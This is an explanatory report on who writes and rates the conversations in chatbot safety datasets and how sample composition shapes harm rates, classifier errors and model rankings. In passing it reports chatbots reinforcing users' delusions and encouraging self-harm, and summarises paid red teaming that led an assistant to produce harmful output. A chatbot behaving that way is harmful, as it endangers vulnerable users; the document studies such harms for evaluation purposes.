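# Who is represented in chatbot safety datasets, and how that shapes the harms and groups that evaluations can see

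## The people in a chatbot safety dataset and how a harm rate is computed from them

A chatbot safety dataset is a collection of prompts or conversations that researchers use to measure how often a chatbot produces harmful text, or to train it to produce less. Harmful text includes slurs and stereotypes, instructions for crimes, dangerous medical advice, and encouragement of self-harm. Most of these datasets label each conversation or reply as harmful or harmless.

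Developers use the labels mainly to calculate harm rates and train safety classifiers. A harm rate is the share of conversations or replies judged harmful. A safety classifier is a model that learns from the labels to sort new text into safe and unsafe. Companies use classifiers to filter live chats, and researchers use them to score chatbots without reading every reply. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) and found that 79% rely on a pass–fail proportion as their main or only measure. They advise calling such a figure an observed frequency, not a probability, because it describes one set of prompts. It also describes one user sample, the people whose conversations, ratings or reports make up the dataset.

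### Where the conversations come from

Many safety datasets contain no outside users. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 open datasets published up to December 2024. About half were written by hand, mostly by the researchers who published them. Language models generated all the prompts in a fifth of the datasets released since 2023. Conversations involving people outside the research team come mainly from paid red teaming, logs of ordinary use, and reports or chat logs from people who say a chatbot harmed them.

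Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a chatbot produce harmful output in order to find its failures. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic paid 324 crowdworkers in the United States to talk to an AI assistant and "make the AI behave badly". The workers chose their own topics and produced 38,961 attacks, though about 50 workers wrote about 80% of them. The workers counted roughly 35% of their attempts as successes. This rate reflects what motivated, paid people could get those particular models to produce, so it doesn't estimate the chance that an ordinary user will encounter something harmful.

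Logs of ordinary use come closer to that. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built *WildChat* by offering free access to ChatGPT to anyone who agreed to share the transcripts, and collected about a million conversations. Visitors needed no account, so the logs record each user's country, browser details and a scrambled internet address, but not their gender, disability or ethnicity. But people who use a free, anonymous chatbot are not a random sample of all chatbot users. *Trust No Bot* (2024), a study of what people disclose in these logs, warns that the arrangement might encourage sensitive or disallowed requests.

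Some harms build up over thousands of messages, and researchers may study them better by first finding people who have experienced them. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had reported psychological harm. They found these people through a survey, press coverage, word of mouth and a support group, and excluded logs that were not in English or showed no sign of delusions. Because everyone in such a sample is there because of harm, researchers can use it to study in detail how the harm unfolds, but not to estimate how common it is.

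The same selection affects tests built from these logs. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used stretches of 18 participants' conversations in which the original chatbot had shown a harmful behaviour, and had newer models reply at the same points. It also re-ran GPT-4o, which had produced most of the original replies. GPT-4o showed delusion-linked behaviours in 50.3% of its new replies, compared with 86.2% in the original transcripts. The researchers expected this gap because they had picked the conversations for being harmful.

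Incident reports lack even the denominator needed to compute a harm rate. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) examines how often chatbots encourage self-harm, or fail to discourage it, when US users seek support. A search of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported failures, found 12 matching entries for 2025. No public source gave the number of conversations to divide by, so the count provides a lower bound on the harm but not a rate.

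### Writers, raters and groups mentioned

Bender and Friedman (2018), in *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, proposed that every language dataset come with a description of the people behind it. They distinguished the speaker who produced the words from the annotator who labelled them, and both from people who are affected by a system but never use it. For chatbot safety, the roles to distinguish are the writer, who typed the human side of a conversation; the rater, who judges whether the conversation or reply is harmful; and the group mentioned, which is the social group the conversation is about. Yoder, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity*, make nearly the same distinction for hate speech, between the identities of the people who produce it, the people who annotate it and the people it targets.

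The people who write and rate a conversation may not belong to the group it mentions. In an invented example, a non-disabled woman asks a chatbot for a funny speech for a colleague's retirement party and adds that he is deaf. The chatbot writes a string of jokes about a man who mishears orders, and a non-disabled rater in another country marks the reply harmless. Someone who sorts the dataset by writer will file this conversation under "non-disabled", while someone who sorts it by topic will file it under "disability".

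Now suppose the deaf colleague himself asks the chatbot about a pain in his chest. He doesn't mention his hearing, and the chatbot tells him to call a helpline and describe his symptoms. He may be unable to follow that advice, but the conversation mentions no group, so a rater who doesn't know who he is has no reason to object. Recruiting deaf writers would add more conversations like this one, while adding prompts about deafness would produce more like the one about the speech.

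Real projects divide the roles in different ways:

- In Anthropic's red teaming the writers scored their own success from 0 to 4, and three other people then re-scored 1,000 of the transcripts. Agreement among the four was low: 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, a scale on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. It rose to 0.49 when Ganguli and colleagues reduced the scores to yes or no.
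- For *ToxicChat* (2023), visitors to a public chatbot demonstration did the writing and four researchers did the labelling.
- Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, took hostile conversations that one set of people had written and gave them to a separate, deliberately mixed pool of raters. Experts recorded the topic of each conversation, such as race or gender.
- Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024), in *STAR*, also chose the group mentioned. Their instructions told red teamers which group to turn the model against, and in most cases raters from that group judged the result.

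Software can also do the rater's job. Zhao and colleagues ran two automatic toxicity classifiers over WildChat. They found that 10.46% of user messages were toxic if a flag from either classifier was enough, but only 3.73% of the same messages were toxic if both had to agree.

### The harm rate as a weighted average

Suppose that every conversation in a dataset belongs to exactly one group. Then:

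overall harm rate = sum over groups of (group's share of the sample × group's harm rate)

The overall harm rate is H = Σ w_g × h_g, where w_g is the share of group g, h_g is its harm rate, and the shares add up to 1. The formula works for conversations grouped by who wrote them or whom they mention, and for individual ratings grouped by who gave them, but the shares will differ with each grouping.

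Suppose a chatbot harms non-disabled writers in 5% of conversations and disabled writers in 20%. If 8% of the writers in a sample are disabled and each writer contributes equally, the overall harm rate is 0.92 × 5% + 0.08 × 20% = 6.2%. If 25% are disabled, it is 0.75 × 5% + 0.25 × 20% = 8.75%. The chatbot and each group's harm rate are the same in both cases, but a developer who compared the two overall rates without looking at the samples might well conclude that one chatbot was safer than another.

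A group with no members in the sample has a share of zero, so it adds nothing to the overall harm rate, whatever its own harm rate. With no disabled writers, the invented chatbot scores 5%, and it would still score 5% if it harmed every disabled person who used it.

A reader also cannot work out a subgroup's harm rate from the overall rate. If 8% of the writers are disabled and the overall rate is 6.2%, the rate for disabled writers could be anywhere from zero to 77.5% (the upper limit assumes that the other writers meet no harm). Finding the actual rate requires a disaggregated result, which gives a figure for each subgroup as well as the total, and this is possible only if someone recorded who the writers were.

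The formula uses each group's share of conversations, which can differ considerably from its share of people when a few writers produce most of the conversations, as they did at Anthropic. A demographic table that counts people will not show this difference. If the disabled writers are 8% of the people but write only 2% of the conversations, the invented chatbot's rate falls to 5.3%.

The mix of people in published tests also affects their pooled harm rates. In *HRGuard* (2026), which concerns manipulation in relationships, the human side is an attacker in half of the dialogues and a victim in the other half. If the victims' half yields almost no harmful assistance, the pooled harm rate is about half the rate among attackers alone. For kinds of harm, Yu and colleagues suggest a partial remedy, which is to multiply each failure rate by how often that kind of request occurs in real use. One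 could do the same for groups of people if the dataset identifies them and their share of real users is known.

### False positives and false negatives

A safety classifier can make two kinds of error. A false positive is harmless text that it flags as unsafe, and a false negative is harmful text that it fails to flag. When a company uses the classifier as a filter, false positives cause the chatbot to refuse harmless requests, which is called over-refusal, and false negatives reach the user.

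Averages also hide these errors. In another invented example, one group supplies 95% of the harmful cases in a test and a second group supplies 5%. The classifier catches 90% of the harmful cases in the large group and 50% in the small one. Out of 1,000 harmful cases, it catches 855 of the large group's 950 and 25 of the small group's 50, or 88% overall. The small group accounts for about a fifth of the misses, despite supplying only 5% of the cases.

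The incentive this creates seems worse to me than the concealment.

 

Raising the small group's catch rate to 90% would lift the overall score by two points, but so would raising the large group's from 90% to about 92%. A team that judges its work by the overall score therefore has no reason to prefer the fix that the small group needs. Suresh and Guttag (2019) describe a similar problem with commercial facial analysis systems in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*. The systems did far worse on dark-skinned women, who appeared in so few of the standard test images that these failures barely lowered the scores.

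False positives are averaged in the same way, but over the harmless cases. A group can have many cases of one kind and few of the other. If it has many harmless cases and few harmful ones, a test may measure over-refusal well for that group but barely measure missed harms.

### Wrong proportions, too few cases, labels that miss harm

A misleading figure can come from three different faults, and collecting more data does not fix all of them. Suresh and Guttag illustrate this with a hypothetical example. An engineer finds that her smile detector misses too many women's smiles, so she collects more pictures of women, and the detector improves. A co-worker whose hiring model underrates women also collects more records of women, but his model does not improve, because it learns from ratings that people gave to candidates and the new ratings are as biased as the old ones.

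Wrong group proportions are the easiest fault to repair. Suppose 8% of the writers in the sample are disabled, compared with 25% of the population of interest. If the dataset identifies the groups and each has enough cases, an analyst can put the population's shares into the formula without collecting new data. The analyst still has to decide which population to use, such as a country's adults, a product's users, or the people most at risk, and can't determine this from the data.

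Having too few cases is a separate problem, because a sample can match the population exactly and still include very few people from a small group. Suresh and Guttag note that a model will probably be less reliable for a group making up 5% of the population, even if its data is perfectly proportional. Small samples also make harm rates harder to measure. If the true harm rate is 20%, an evaluation with eight conversations from disabled writers has about a one-in-six chance of finding no harm.

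When raters miss what a group regards as harmful, the group's measured harm rate is too low, and reweighting cannot correct it. Suppose that raters notice only half of the harm to disabled writers in the invented example, so that their measured rate falls from 20% to 10%. The sample with 25% disabled writers then has an overall harm rate of 6.25%, almost exactly the rate that the sample with 8% had under accurate labels, even though the group's share is about three times as large.

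*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect with an AI model as judge. The model scored the safety of chatbots' health and financial advice at about 5 out of 7 when given no information about the user, and at about 3 when given the profile of a highly vulnerable user. The researchers did not check these scores against a large set of human ratings, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. Choosing raters from the group concerned may not fully solve the problem either. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), which studies slurs that communities have reclaimed, argues that comparing in-group raters (members of the group mentioned) with out-group raters treats all members as if they experienced hate in the same way.

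People who accept this arithmetic still disagree about what to do. One view is that developers should recruit diverse writers and raters and record who they are, since safety is, as Aroyo and colleagues put it, "socially and culturally situated". Another is that developers should write group coverage into the test, as Weidinger and colleagues did by telling testers which groups to attack, so that coverage does not depend on who signs up. A third is that developers should rely less on demographic labels, because they explain too little about how people judge and cost too much to collect. These views differ on four questions of fact: whether the rater's group changes how much harm is counted, whether the choice of users changes which harms are found, whether classifiers and chatbots make more errors for groups with little coverage in the data, and whether results for small groups can be trusted.

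## What datasets report about gender, sexual orientation, disability, ethnicity and culture

Researchers can answer these questions from existing data only if they know who wrote and who rated the conversations. Few projects publish this information, and those that do have usually run one short survey and reported the totals in an appendix.

### The writers and raters of LaMDA

*LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022), a paper on the chatbot of the same name that Google developed before the release of ChatGPT, provides an early and unusually full demographic record. It includes one table for the people who wrote test conversations and another for the people who rated them for safety.

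The people who wrote to LaMDA were Google employees and crowdworkers, all in the United States. In some sessions they could talk about anything, in others they had to raise a topic they considered sensitive, and in others they tried to provoke an unsafe reply. A separate pool of 116 US crowdworkers then judged the replies, with three people judging each one. Google used their labels to train the classifier that filtered LaMDA's output.

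The writers and raters were quite different, which a single table of all participants would have hidden. White people made up 62% of the writers but 41% of the raters, and Black people made up 13% of the writers but 27% of the raters. Men were 60% of the writers and 53% of the raters, and 44% of the writers had a graduate or professional degree, compared with 27% of the raters. So the people who decided what to ask LaMDA were more often white, male and highly educated than the people who decided whether its answers were acceptable.

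Other comparisons between the writers and raters are not possible because their surveys asked different questions. The writers' table has a single yes-or-no row for LGBTQ+, while the raters' table lists seven answers on sexual orientation and has a separate question about being transgender, to which 4% said yes. Twenty crowdworkers among the writers filled in another version of the survey, which had no nonbinary option and allowed only one ethnicity.

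The writers' percentages also include some people more than once, because several volunteers attended multiple sessions and Google had removed names from the surveys. Removing the names also meant that a person's answers could not be linked to their conversations, so the tables can't be used to calculate a harm rate for, say, disabled writers.

Google's safety rules forbid unjust treatment based on caste, religion, nationality, immigration status and veteran status, among other characteristics. Google's tables contain none of these, apart from a row for Jewish writers under ethnicity, so readers can't tell whether anyone who rated a remark about caste had experienced caste discrimination. Thoppilan and colleagues acknowledge that their crowdworkers may not reflect LaMDA's users, and give age as the example. More than half of the writers were between 25 and 34, and none were 65 or older.

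### Anthropic's red team

Anthropic's red-teaming dataset has a more detailed table, but it covers only the 115 of 324 attack writers who responded to a survey by Ganguli and colleagues. Sixty were women, 54 were men and one was nonbinary. Ninety-four were white (81.7%), ten were Black, three were Asian and one was Hispanic. Ninety-four were heterosexual, fourteen were bisexual and five were gay or lesbian. Most respondents (106, or 92%) reported no disability. Four reported difficulty walking or moving, and none reported difficulty hearing.

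White workers in Anthropic's survey were over-represented by more than 20 percentage points compared with the Census Bureau's national estimate of about 59% for people who are white and not Hispanic. Ganguli and colleagues called them slightly over-represented, but they used the bureau's 75.8% estimate, which includes white Hispanic people because the census asks about Hispanic origin separately from race. The 59% estimate is the closer match because the survey listed Hispanic as one of the ethnicities, and the counts add up to exactly 115, which suggests that each person gave a single answer.

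The same census estimates put Hispanic people at about 19% of the population and Black people at about 14%. In a group of 115, that would be about 22 Hispanic people instead of one, and 16 Black people instead of ten. In the Census Bureau's yearly household survey, about 13% of Americans had a disability, which would be 15 people instead of nine. Age probably explains some of that shortfall, since disability is much more common in old age and only two respondents were over 64. College graduates were about twice as common in the group as in the population.

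Sexual minorities, however, were well represented in Anthropic's survey, where 17% of respondents were bisexual, gay or lesbian. The census does not ask about sexual orientation, but Gallup's polls at the time found that about 7% of US adults identified as LGBT, a broader category.

Anthropic collected the survey anonymously, so Ganguli and colleagues could not check whether workers from different groups attacked the model in different ways or succeeded more often. The later PRISM project showed that survey answers can stay linked to conversations if participants consent, but that link can't be recovered for this dataset.

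The other limit is that about 15% of the workers wrote 80% of the attacks, an average of more than 600 each. The one Hispanic respondent may have written hundreds of attacks or only a handful. The most prolific writers may all be among the 209 workers who never answered the survey. In that case, the workers described in the table would have written at most a fifth of the dataset.

The topics of these workers' attacks are better documented than the workers themselves. Reviewers read a random sample of 1,000 attacks, about 3% of the total, and gave each up to two of 20 topic labels. The most common were discrimination and injustice, hate speech and offensive language, violence and incitement, non-violent unethical behaviour such as lying or cheating, and bullying and harassment. Less common topics included child abuse, self-harm, sexual exploitation and human trafficking, terrorism and organised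 crime, and animal abuse. Reviewers also used the label "Other" frequently, so the named topics left out a fair amount of what the workers tried.

These counts are not a ranking of real dangers. Anthropic encouraged workers to stay within what they could tolerate, which may be one reason self-harm and child abuse are rare in the data. Workers also earned money per set of five conversations, and some reused a formula to finish faster. The labels don't identify the group mentioned, so an attack about disabled people and one about immigrants could both be labeled "discrimination and injustice".

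### One disabled rater among two hundred

A dataset can mention a group often and still have almost no raters from that group. *KoSBI* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2023) is a Korean dataset for filtering social bias out of language model output. It contains 34,214 pairs of sentences, rather than chats, about 72 social groups. The language model HyperCLOVA generated the sentences from a small stock of examples, with hardly any human writers involved. The people in this dataset are its 200 raters, who marked the sentences safe or unsafe.

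One of the 200 raters said they were LGBTQ+ and one said they were disabled. All the raters came from South Korea except one, who came from China. Yet the sentences cover gay people, disabled people and eleven groups defined by race, ethnicity or nationality, including North Koreans, Japanese people and Africans.

Three raters judged each pair, and the majority decided. If the work was spread evenly and at random, the LGBTQ+ rater saw about 1.5% of the pairs. More than 98% of the sentences about gay people would then have gone to three raters who had called themselves straight or declined to say. In the remaining cases, the other two raters could outvote the LGBTQ+ rater.

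With 103 women and 96 men available, Lee and colleagues made sure that every pair had at least one rater of each. They could not have done anything similar for sexual orientation or disability without recruiting more people.

None of this proves that the labels are wrong. Agreement between raters was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.256 (read in the same way as Fleiss's kappa), but Lee and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of judging each sentence in light of the one before it. We cannot tell from the demographic table whether raters from the groups mentioned would have decided differently.

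### Chatbot users in studies and in public logs

Chatbot studies can recruit a substantial number of disabled participants. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of personalisation, recruited people through the survey platform Prolific to talk with a chatbot about their relationships once a day for five days. The study does not estimate a harm rate, but its 992 participants were real users who wrote their own messages, and its appendix reports both disability and sexual orientation. Of these participants, 246 (24.8%) had a long-term health condition or disability.

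Some of the difference from Anthropic's 8% must come from the wording of the question, because "long-term health condition" includes many people who would not report difficulty with seeing, moving or self-care. Even so, a group of 246 people, unlike one of nine, is large enough to compare with the rest of the sample.

The data on sexual orientation are weaker. Akbulut and colleagues list 602 participants as heterosexual, 254 as unknown and 136 in all other categories combined. Their table records sex only as male or female, except for eight people whose sex is unknown or who preferred not to say.

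The table below compares these samples. The figures in brackets are the shares of people who declined to answer or whose answers are missing.

| Sample | Women | Heterosexual | Disabled | Ethnicity or origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thoppilan and colleagues: writers | 37% | 64% answered "no" to LGBTQ+ (18%) | 12% (3%) | 62% white, 13% Black, 14% Hispanic |
| Thoppilan and colleagues: 116 raters | 46% | 72% (7%) | 15% (7%) | 41% white, 27% Black, 15% Hispanic |
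| Ganguli and colleagues: 115 of 324 writers | 52% | 82% (0%) | 8% | 82% white, 9% Black, 1% Hispanic |
| Lee and colleagues: 200 raters | 52% | 94% (6%) | 0.5% (2.5%) | 99.5% from South Korea |
| Akbulut and colleagues: 992 chatbot users | 39% | 61% (26%) | 25% (9%) | 51% white, 20% Black, 11% mixed |

Public chat logs do not provide the details needed for any row of this table. WildChat lacks them, and so does LMSYS-Chat-1M, another log of about a million conversations with freely available chatbots. LMSYS-Chat-1M includes the model, language and an automatic moderation result for each conversation, but no profile of the user.

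An analyst can search such logs for people who mention their own identity, but will find only those who had a reason to bring it up. The search would miss the deaf man from the earlier example, who asked about chest pain without mentioning his hearing. It would also return many conversations in which users mention someone else's disability, which don't reveal whether the users are disabled themselves. The logs can therefore show how chatbots respond when a conversation mentions a group, but they are poor evidence of how chatbots treat members of that group in general.

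### How often researchers report who their raters were

These projects are exceptions. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,603 papers on language technology published from 2018 to 2025. The papers described 2,667 annotation tasks, in which people label, score or write text under one set of instructions. A language model extracted the details from each paper. The model matched the agreed answers about as well as individual coders matched each other on a test set of 72 tasks that people had coded by hand.

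The audit counted an attribute as reported only if the paper gave actual figures for it. The rates for the whole period follow from its counts for the years before and after 2022:

| Attribute of the annotators | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 22.2% | 47.0% | 39.9% |
| Country of residence | 11.9% | 14.7% | 13.9% |
| Gender | 1.0% | 8.3% | 6.2% |
| Age | 0.8% | 7.3% | 5.4% |
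| Country of origin | 0.5% | 2.9% | 2.2% |
| Political orientation | 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.6% |

The figure for education is too high because the coding rules counted education as reported whenever a paper described its annotators as experts, even if it said nothing about their schooling. Papers used experts more often after 2022, so some of the increase in reported education comes from this rule. A reported country of residence can also mean very little, because researchers often restrict a crowdsourcing job to workers in one country and then mention the restriction.

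Ethnicity, disability and sexual orientation are missing from the table because they are not among the audit's 26 categories, although political orientation is, and almost nobody reports it. Kunilovskaya and colleagues recommend that papers on subjective tasks report annotators' backgrounds, but the examples they give also omit these three characteristics. A research team could therefore report everything on that list without asking whether any of its annotators were disabled.

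Papers much more often described how they had found their annotators (90.4% of tasks) and what expertise the annotators had (86.5%). Companies also identify testers by their professional background. Anthropic, for example, credits some of the outside testing of its Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models to safety researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. An affiliation helps readers judge the testers' competence and independence, but it doesn't show their gender, ethnicity or disability.

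The audit covers every kind of language research, and for much of it these omissions are harmless. For example, annotators' sexual orientation rarely matters when the task is marking up verbs. It is more worrying that papers on hate speech, bias and similar subjects did not report their annotation systematically better than the rest, although they gave demographic details somewhat more often. Studies that used people to evaluate a model's output also reported less than studies that used them to build a dataset, and measuring a harm rate requires evaluating output. The true reporting rates may be lower still, because Kunilovskaya and colleagues searched for papers that mention annotation in the title or abstract.

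Hate speech datasets offer a closer comparison for safety work. Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025), in *Web(er) of Hate*, reviewed 135 hate speech datasets in 36 languages and found that 78 (58%) reported nothing about their annotators' demographics. Age and gender each appeared in 33 datasets, education in 18, nationality or other location information in 18, and sexual orientation in only six.

About a quarter of these hate speech datasets report gender, four times the rate in the general audit. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the audit counted tasks rather than datasets and required actual numbers. People who study hate speech are probably more alert to missing demographic information than their colleagues, though most of their datasets still don't report gender.

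### People whom the categories hide

Reported demographics can also mislead, because they depend on the categories researchers choose. Anthropic used US census categories, and Google's were similar. These make some sense for American workers, but they would have been useless in Korea, where nearly all of the raters would have ticked "Asian". Lee and colleagues instead asked raters which part of the country they came from, because there is prejudice in Korea based on people's home regions. Their 72 demographic groups also include North Koreans, ethnic Koreans from abroad and families with a foreign parent or spouse, none of which the US categories list separately.

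Ethnic labels make figures hard to compare even within the United States. The census of the time counted people of Middle Eastern or North African descent as white, while Google and Anthropic listed them separately, so their white shares are not directly comparable with the census figure. Among LaMDA's raters, 13% identified as American Indian or Alaska Native, compared with about 3% in the census, even counting everyone of mixed descent. The supplier may have recruited Native Americans deliberately, or many people may mention a distant ancestor when a form lets them choose several answers, and the table fits both explanations.

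The categories "other" and "mixed" are convenient when compiling a table, but readers learn almost nothing from them because the people they group may have very little in common. In the study by Akbulut and colleagues, these two rows together hold 164 people, more than the 101 in the row for Asian participants.

Missing answers matter most when the group is small. Among the Korean raters, one said they were LGBTQ+ and twelve preferred not to state their sexual orientation, so the true LGBTQ+ share could be anywhere from 0.5% to 6.5%. For LaMDA's writers, it lies between 18% and 36%, because another 18% declined or left the question blank. Analysts who drop the missing answers assume that people who didn't answer resemble those who did, which is risky because people can lose a job or their family for being openly LGBTQ+.

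Disability is the most simplified of these categories. The table for LaMDA's writers puts blindness, deafness, motor and speech difficulties, mental health conditions, cognitive difficulties and learning challenges into one row, which holds 12% of the writers. It doesn't show how many writers had each condition. People with different conditions would run into quite different failures. A blind writer might notice that a chatbot's answer makes no sense when a screen reader reads it aloud, and a writer with depression might notice a callous reply to a remark about feeling worthless.

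Anthropic's survey separated types of disability, and no respondent had difficulty hearing. A yes-or-no question would have shown only that 8% of respondents were disabled, and a reader might have assumed that at least one of them could spot the problem with telling a deaf man to phone a helpline.

Most datasets describe people's culture only by country, or not at all. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found country of residence reported about six times as often as country of origin, although origin is probably a better guide to the norms a person grew up with. A nurse who moved from Manila to Dubai last year and her Emirati neighbour both count as residents of the United Arab Emirates. A better approach is the questionnaire in the DeepMind study, which covered where participants had spent their childhood, what language they had spoken then, where they had gone to school and which cultures had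 influenced them. Such answers take longer to collect, are harder to put in a table and can identify a person, especially in combination.

Nearly all of these tables list one attribute at a time, so they don't show how many people belong to an intersectional group. Anthropic's respondents included ten Black people and 60 women, but the number of Black women could be anywhere from zero to ten. Labels for the groups mentioned in texts have the same weakness. In 24 of the hate speech datasets that Wang and colleagues reviewed, annotators had to give each text a single label from mutually exclusive categories. If the categories are racism and sexism, an insult aimed at Black women has to go under one or the other, and a classifier trained on those labels has no examples labeled as both.

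## The case for recruiting diverse participants and recording who they are

Supporters of broad recruitment argue that harm is partly a social judgement. People decide whether a joke about a deaf colleague is harmful partly from their own experience. Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022) write in *CrowdWorkSheets* that the people paid to label data, or "annotators", "are not interchangeable", and that experience of a problem is a form of expertise, as a doctor's training is for labelling medical scans. One of their examples is online harassment. Women face more sexual harassment online than men do, and among people who have experienced online abuse, women are more likely to identify it as abuse. A mostly male pool could therefore label a harassment dataset carefully and consistently but still miss some of the harassment.

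Recording who took part also matters because, as Bender and Friedman point out, the characteristics of test data "affect what can be measured about system performance". Without a record of who wrote and rated the conversations, a reader can't tell whether a chatbot looks safe because it is safe or because the sample left out the people it harms. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, searched 1,062 candidate records and found only eight safety datasets that report both their raters' demographics and where the raters come from. They also estimate that without adequate cultural coverage, raters would probably mark about 10% of the items in those datasets as safe even though people from some cultural background consider them unsafe.

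### How PRISM links people to their ratings

PRISM, one of the eight, comes closest to this ideal. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries of birth through Prolific in late 2023. Each person first filled in a survey covering age, gender, education, employment, marital status, ethnicity, religion, English proficiency, and countries of birth and residence. Participants described their ethnicity and religion in their own words, giving 264 different answers for ethnicity. The researchers then sorted the answers by hand into broad groups. Participants also wrote a short account of their values and how they thought an AI should behave.

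Most participants (1,396) went on to talk to chatbots. Kirk and colleagues asked each of them for six conversations: two about anything, two about something important to the participant, and two about something that people in the participant's community would disagree on. Up to four models, from a pool of 21, answered the opening message. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software stored as a number from 1 to 100 without showing it. The top-rated model then continued the conversation, offering two replies at each turn. This produced 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated replies.

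Every rating in Kirk and colleagues' dataset has an anonymous ID that links it to the profile of the person who gave it. Analysts can therefore calculate results for any group the survey identified, including groups that Kirk and colleagues did not compare. Google and Anthropic lost the link between ratings and profiles when they collected their surveys without names.

PRISM provides limited evidence about safety. Participants rate only responses to their own prompts, so a group that gives low scores may have judged more strictly or asked harder questions. The ratings also measure preference, not harm, and an OpenAI moderation tool flagged only 634 of the 106,554 pieces of text, or 0.6% (the paper's main text gives 0.06%, a tenth of what its own counts imply). PRISM is therefore better evidence that the choice of participants affects an evaluation than that it affects a harm rate.

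### How topics and rankings varied with the sample

Kirk and colleagues used software that sorted about 70% of the opening messages into 22 topics. They then tested whether gender, age, ethnicity, religion and region of birth predicted each topic, holding the other attributes and the type of conversation constant. About 11% of these relationships were statistically significant, compared with the 1% or so expected by chance. Women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more than men did, older people asked more about elections and travel, and Americans asked about abortion more than people from any other region. A fifth of the messages from non-binary participants (only 14 messages) were on gender and LGBTQ+ issues, compared with 3.6% of all messages.

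The instructions had a more consistent effect. The type of conversation participants chose was significantly related to every topic except climate change. Kirk and colleagues also found that 84% of small clusters of very similar messages were at least as demographically mixed as a random draw would be. So different people bring different topics, but a one-line instruction about what to discuss seems to change the topics at least as much.

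Model rankings also changed with where participants came from. Google's PaLM 2 fell four places when only American participants counted, a small Llama model fell seven places among participants from Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven among participants from Africa. These are large shifts in a list of 21 models. But some of the seven-place shifts are probably noise, because only 60 participants came from Asia and 118 from Africa, and Kirk and colleagues found that even random samples of 100 people produced very unstable rankings among the top ten models.

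Kirk and colleagues simulated a small panel picking one model for everybody, and measured how much the wider US sample liked the choice. Panels of 10 people picked worse models more often than panels of 100. Panels of 100 men tended to pick models that the whole sample liked less than those picked by mixed panels. Panels of 100 white people appeared to do better than mixed panels on the overall average, but their choices left non-white participants worse off. A developer who looked only at the average would have preferred the white panels. Even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite when it appeared alongside three others.

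### Who was missing from PRISM

All the participants were English-speaking internet users who do paid online tasks, and 99% of the text is in English. About 65% of participants were white and 59% had a university degree. The regional groups were also narrower than their labels suggest. Of the 50 people from the Middle East, 47 came from Israel, and 91 of the 118 from Africa came from South Africa, the only African country where Prolific had workers who met the entry criteria. Only 31 participants were Muslim and five were Hindu, though each religion has more than a billion followers.

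PRISM's list of standard demographics omits disability and sexual orientation, though Anthropic's much smaller survey covered both. Saakyan and colleagues' summary of the other datasets they found lists sexual orientation for one of the eight and disability for none.

### Representative and balanced samples

A diverse sample can be representative or balanced. In a representative sample, each group has the same share as in the population, so the overall harm rate estimates the population's. In a balanced sample, each group has a similar number of members, so even groups that are small in the population have enough people to study.

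Suppose that 2% of a chatbot's users belong to some group, and that the chatbot does harm in 20% of their conversations and 5% of everyone else's, for an overall rate of 5.3%. A representative sample of 1,000 writers with one conversation each would estimate the overall rate fairly well, but it would include only about 20 members of the group. A balanced sample, with 500 writers from the group and 500 from outside it, would give a good estimate for the group, but its raw overall rate would be 12.5%, more than double the true rate.

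Reweighting the balanced sample to the group's real 2% share brings the rate back to 5.3%, but the estimate is less precise because half of the writers now carry 98% of the weight. It is about as reliable as one from a representative sample of 550 people, so nearly half of the recruiting budget has gone on the small group. That may well be worth the money, but a team that wants to study ten small groups this way needs thousands of participants. It also needs to know each group's share of the population, and for many groups and most chatbots nobody has published that figure.

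PRISM's designers ran into these limits. They wanted representative samples for the United Kingdom and the United States, and a spread of other countries with numbers balanced by region and, if possible, by gender. Adjusting the two national samples to fit census figures left 243 people in the British sample and 230 in the American one, and some groups were still off by about seven percentage points. Samples this small are hard to match on several attributes at once. Matching the census proportions would have required 0.83 of a Black woman aged 18 to 24, and no Asian women aged 45 to 54 were available. The census tables counted only men and women, so Kirk and colleagues removed all non-binary participants, the smallest gender group, before matching.

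### Larger samples and more countries

A large enough project can balance the groups it samples and then weight the results to match the population. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) did this with 23,404 people in the United Kingdom and the United States. The researchers set up 22 groups defined by country and either age, ethnicity or political affiliation, and collected between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons of chatbots from each group. They then weighted the results to match census data. All three work for Prolific, which sells access to participants and so has an interest in showing that participants matter.

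Age mattered most in their data. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral model ranked second among British adults under 35 and tenth among those aged 55 or over. These groups are large, so chance is a much less likely explanation for the differences than it was for PRISM's regions.

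In the same study, Petrova and colleagues asked participants which of two chatbots was better on trust, ethics and safety. Participants called it a tie 65% of the time, compared with 10% when asked which was better overall. They chose their own topics, and in most everyday conversations neither chatbot does anything unsafe enough to notice. Even tens of thousands of carefully recruited people may therefore produce few useful judgements about harm unless researchers steer them towards risky subjects.

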